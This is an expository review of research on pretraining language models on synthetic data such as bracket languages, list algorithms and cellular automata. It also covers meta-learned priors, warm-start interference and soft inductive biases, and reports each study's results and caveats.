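Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained transformers on strings from artificial languages before training them on English. Most of these languages consist of matched brackets, which can nest inside one another as clauses do. The team expected a language to help the transformers learn English if it had hierarchical structure and its rule could be written in C-RASP, a restricted programming language. A transformer can implement any C-RASP program, and earlier work suggested that transformers learn such rules well enough to apply them to strings longer than those they were trained on.

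| Language | Example | Hierarchical | In C-RASP | Effect on English loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck (one kind of bracket) | `((()))` | yes | yes | helped |
| k-Dyck (many kinds, nested) | `([{}])` | yes | no | helped more |
| k-Shuffle Dyck (many kinds, may cross) | `([{])}` | yes | yes | helped most |
| ww (a string and its copy) | `123123` | no | no | did not help |

The results fit the hypothesis only partly, because 1-Dyck meets both conditions but helped less than k-Dyck, which meets only one. The number of symbols may also matter, since 1-Dyck had two and the other languages had 128.

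These comparisons used a model with 160 million weights and about 665 million tokens of English web text. Around 30 million tokens of k-Shuffle Dyck worked best, and larger amounts made the English loss worse again. Random strings did harm at the one amount tested, so not just any extra training helps. Hu and colleagues also generated strings that matched k-Shuffle Dyck in how often single symbols, pairs or triples occurred, but ignored its bracket rule. These worked less well than k-Shuffle Dyck itself.

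They then trained a model with 1 billion weights on 1.63 billion tokens of English. When trained on k-Shuffle Dyck first, the model reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English. The model was also better at telling grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones despite having the same loss, so the brackets probably changed what it learned as well as how fast. Results from the copying language support this, since training on it first improved the smaller model's grammatical judgements without lowering its loss. Starting with a similar amount of extra English did not improve those judgements.

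After the bracket training, Hu and colleagues removed the half of the network's attention heads that it needed least, to find out what it had kept. They then trained the full network on English and switched off the same half. The remaining heads did much better on English than a random half, and better than the switched-off half. The full network did better still, so heads outside this group had also learned something useful. Judgements about word forms depended on them more than judgements about sentence structure did.

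### Lists and cellular automata

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (*Procedural Pretraining*, 2026) used short algorithms to generate data that look even less like language. Three of the most useful tasks were sorting a list, deleting repeated items from a list, and merging two lists without duplicates. The table shows how much of the usual data small language models then needed to reach the same loss.

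| Main data | Usual amount | Procedural tokens added | Share of usual amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million tokens | 2.1 million | 55% |
| Computer code | 1 billion tokens | 2.1 million | 67% |
| Maths exercises | 1.6 billion tokens | 10.4 million | 86% |

For web text, each procedural token replaced about 140 ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues tested several simpler explanations on small algorithmic tasks. Shuffling the symbols within each procedural sequence eliminated the benefit. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement, removed most of it. A penalty that sharpened attention did not reproduce it. However, the earlier *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that shuffled weights kept part of the benefit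 for sorting and language modelling. The sizes of the weights therefore seem to explain some of the improvement on those tasks.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every time step, a small network takes a cell and its eight neighbours as input and sets the cell's next state. The network's weights are random and never trained, and each sequence uses a new network. The language model reads successive grids as a string of tokens, each standing for a block of four cells. To predict the next token well, it must infer the hidden rule from the earlier grids. The team kept only sequences that a file-compression program could not shrink to less than half their size, which removed the most repetitive ones.

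Models with 400 million to 3 billion weights were first trained on 164 million tokens of automata data. When then trained on text, maths or code, they reached the loss of a model that had skipped this first stage 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. On the larger text collection, their final perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss per token) was 4% to 6% lower. Starting with automata also worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. The effect on reasoning tests was less consistent. When a model could make 32 attempts at each school maths problem, the share it solved rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%.

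The best automata depended on the main task. Web text, which is hard to compress, benefited most from the least compressible sequences, while more regular sequences worked best for code. This resembles the earlier finding that the best activation function depends on the task, except that here the designer adjusts the data rather than the architecture.

### Which layers carry the benefit

To locate the useful changes, researchers keep the trained weights in some layers and reinitialize the others randomly before the main task. Results differ between studies.

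| Study | Main task | Layers that carried most of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | English text | fully connected |
| Jiang and colleagues | Code without comments | attention |
| Jiang and colleagues | Code with comments, maths exercises | both |
| Lee and colleagues | Web text | attention |
| Lee and colleagues | Code with comments | attention |

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, keeping only the fully connected layers reduced the English web text needed to 42% of the usual amount, compared with 55% for keeping every layer. But Lee and colleagues found that keeping these layers made results on web text worse. Training on lists may affect these layers differently from training on cellular automata, and the models also differed in size.

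The attention layers offer a plausible mechanism for how training on automata carries over to language. Some attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that came after it. Models trained on automata had 22 times as many of these heads as random networks did. These heads help a model continue a pattern it has already seen, whether of cells or words.

Keeping all the weights from earlier training can reduce accuracy on a new task. Shinnick and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to copy sequences and then to look up a value in a long list. It reached 18.8% accuracy on the lookup task when it kept all the weights from the copying task, but 99.0% when it kept only the attention weights. The fully connected layers had apparently learned something specific to copying that interfered with lookup.

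### From abstract sequences to molecules

The benefit can also carry over to chemistry. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (Friedemann, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer on abstract sequences, then on 250,000 molecules written as text, then on measured properties of molecules. Learning to reverse a sequence reduced the error in predicting how readily a molecule dissolves in fat by 4.8% relative to the baseline. A public version of the model, trained on about 100 million molecules, improved on the same baseline by 5.35%.

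That comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit. The improvement was only about 1.6 times the spread between the baseline's three runs, and the team had used the same property to choose the length and difficulty of the procedural training. On a second property, reversal reduced the error by less, 1.9%, but more consistently. On a third, with only 642 molecules, four of the five procedural tasks increased the average error, though the runs varied too much to show a clear effect.

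An earlier task's resemblance to the main task was a poor predictor of how much it helped. Chemists' text notation for molecules uses nested parentheses for branches, so training first on bracket languages helped the model learn the notation faster at first. This advantage soon faded, and training first on reversal, which has no obvious connection to molecules, gave the best final results.

Too much procedural training was also harmful here. In tests without the intermediate training on molecules, 6,000 steps on a bracket language with 128 kinds of bracket reduced the error by 9.6%, but 24,000 steps increased it by 13.3%. By then the model had solved the bracket task almost perfectly. For the bracket languages, keeping only the attention layers prevented this harm, which suggests the fully connected layers had become too specialised.

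### Learning a prior from many languages

Meta-learning trains a network's starting weights specifically to help later training, whereas the first stage in these experiments doesn't measure whether it will help the second. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used meta-learning to give a network the preferences of a Bayesian model, which learns by combining a chosen prior with data. They sampled many artificial languages from a prior that favored simple ones, then trained an LSTM on them using the meta-learning method MAML.

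For each sampled language $i$, MAML copies the current starting weights $\theta$ and trains the copy briefly on a few strings. It then tests the copy on other strings from the same language and adjusts $\theta$ so that future copies will do better after their brief training. With one training step per language, the two updates are

$$\phi_i=\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{test}}(\phi_i),$$

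where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates.

An example with one weight shows how a starting point can act as a prior. Suppose each task is to estimate a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 4 and variance 1, from one measurement with noise of variance 1. With the loss $\tfrac12(w-y)^2$ and step size $\alpha=0.5$, MAML learns to start at 4. If the measurement is 6, one step moves the estimate to 5, which is exactly the Bayesian answer. A model that starts at 0 would move to 3.

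After meta-training, McCoy and Griffiths' network could learn new formal languages from a few examples, as a Bayesian model can. It could also learn from ordinary English text, which is usually impractical for Bayesian models of this kind. When trained on English, it handled recursion (phrases inside phrases of the same type) and priming (the tendency to reuse a recent sentence structure) better than a standard network did.

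Researchers disagree about what the network acquired. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue that meta-training builds reusable mechanisms into the weights, which the network can use to learn new languages, rather than a general preference for simple languages. A mechanism for counting, for instance, would help with any language whose strings must contain equal numbers of two symbols. If a simple language required an unfamiliar mechanism, a simplicity prior would make it easy to learn, but a stock of other mechanisms would not. Fast learning of simple languages therefore doesn't by itself show that the network has a simplicity prior.

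### How long the head start lasts

Many of the reported savings come from short training runs. A common rule of thumb is to train a language model on about 20 tokens per weight. Hu and colleagues trained their larger model on fewer than two, and Jiang and colleagues trained their web-text model on about five. Earlier training should help most near the start of a run, so these savings may be larger than a developer would see in a full-length run.

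Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) observed such a decline in *PRECOCIAL*. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the procedural data, and kept each version that gave a small transformer a lower loss on the main task. The final programs beat the alternatives throughout, but their lead in perplexity shrank from 0.78–1.55 after 2,000 steps on the main task to 0.06–0.14 after 20,000. Gu and colleagues describe the benefit as faster learning, and compare it to pretraining on photographs, where object detectors trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones after enough training.

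Lee and colleagues found a more durable advantage. Their 3-billion-weight model trained on 98 billion tokens of text, or about 33 per weight, and its percentage improvement in perplexity persisted throughout training. Gu and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale. Their main model had 0.69 million weights and trained on about 10,000 documents per dataset. Neither result shows what would happen over the trillions of tokens used to train leading models.

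### When earlier training gets in the way

Earlier training can do lasting harm even when it uses part of the same dataset. In a warm-start experiment, one network trains on some of the data and then on all of it, while another trains on all of it from random weights. The warm-started network often does worse on test images. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports this gap for networks that trained for 100 passes on half the data and then 100 on the full set. The comparison network trained for only 100 passes in total, so too little training can't explain the gap. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* suggests that learned features may be much harder to overwrite than random weights.

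The best remedy depended on the network. Penalties on the weights more than closed the gap in most of the smaller networks but did not help the larger VGG-16, where partly resetting the weights worked well. A remedy can also raise accuracy without making old features easier to replace. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025), ordinary dropout raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points in a warm-started network and by 10.1 points in one trained from scratch, so most of its effect did not depend on the warm start.

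*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang et al., 2026) traced one source of such interference. People and small ReLU networks learned to sort eight pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Before this task, each network learned another task that depended on either a single feature or a combination of two.

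To measure how many dimensions a network's hidden layer used, the team calculated the participation ratio,

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the hidden activations along their $i$th principal direction. Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 9 and 1 give 1.2. The ratio was 1.09 after the one-feature task and 2.93 after the two-feature task. Networks with the one-feature background then learned the exceptions slightly less well, at 70.8% against 73.8%. Features that a network has stopped representing produce almost no activation, so they get almost no gradient when they become useful again.

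The order of examples within the new task also affected accuracy. Rubruck and colleagues compared a random order with a curriculum that began with only rule-following bugs and gradually added exceptions. Every order showed each bug equally often. In networks without earlier training, the curriculum raised test accuracy on exceptions by 7.1 percentage points and lowered it on the other bugs by 2.4. The opposite order lowered accuracy on exceptions by 12.9 points. When all the networks finished with an identical mixed block of examples, the curriculum's gain on exceptions shrank but remained, while both drops in accuracy disappeared, so the drops came from what the networks had seen most recently.

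The curriculum improved performance on exceptions by 5.1 points in networks that had first learned the one-feature task and by 1.8 points in the others. This difference vanished when the team froze the hidden layer, which supports the idea that the narrowed features caused it. In a parallel experiment with 1,027 people, those who had learned the one-feature task also gained more from the curriculum. However, the networks had only 32 hidden units, and the researchers note that curricula often bring little or no benefit in ordinary supervised training.

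### Soft constraints

All these effects are preferences that further data can change. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that inductive biases in large networks generally work this way. Language models acquire much of the structure of language through many soft constraints, some specific to language and others useful for many kinds of task. Linguists, by contrast, have often assumed that children can learn a language only because fixed rules limit which grammars they can consider. Language models can learn artificial languages that break the usual patterns of human grammar, but in one study every such variant was harder for them to learn than English.

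Rawski and Heinz object that every learner also has hard limits, since no network can represent an uncomputable function. Futrell and Mahowald accept this but consider it trivial. The random-label experiment supports their view, because the functions those networks could represent explained little about which ones they learned.

A soft preference should have the largest effect when data are scarce. Suppose a learner initially considers rule A 1,000 times as probable as rule B, and each example is twice as likely under B. After three examples the learner still favours A by 125 to 1, but after ten it slightly favours B. If a fixed constraint excluded B, no number of examples would make the learner favour it. Friedemann and colleagues varied the number of labelled molecules from 1,000 to about 108,000 and found that the effect of a soft preference was largest on small datasets.

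Gradient descent doesn't adjust a network's preferences this neatly in response to evidence, though, so a soft preference can act like a fixed rule throughout training. In the bug experiment, 5 of the 63 networks trained in random order never reached 60% accuracy on the exceptions, although they could represent the correct answer and saw the exceptions in every block.
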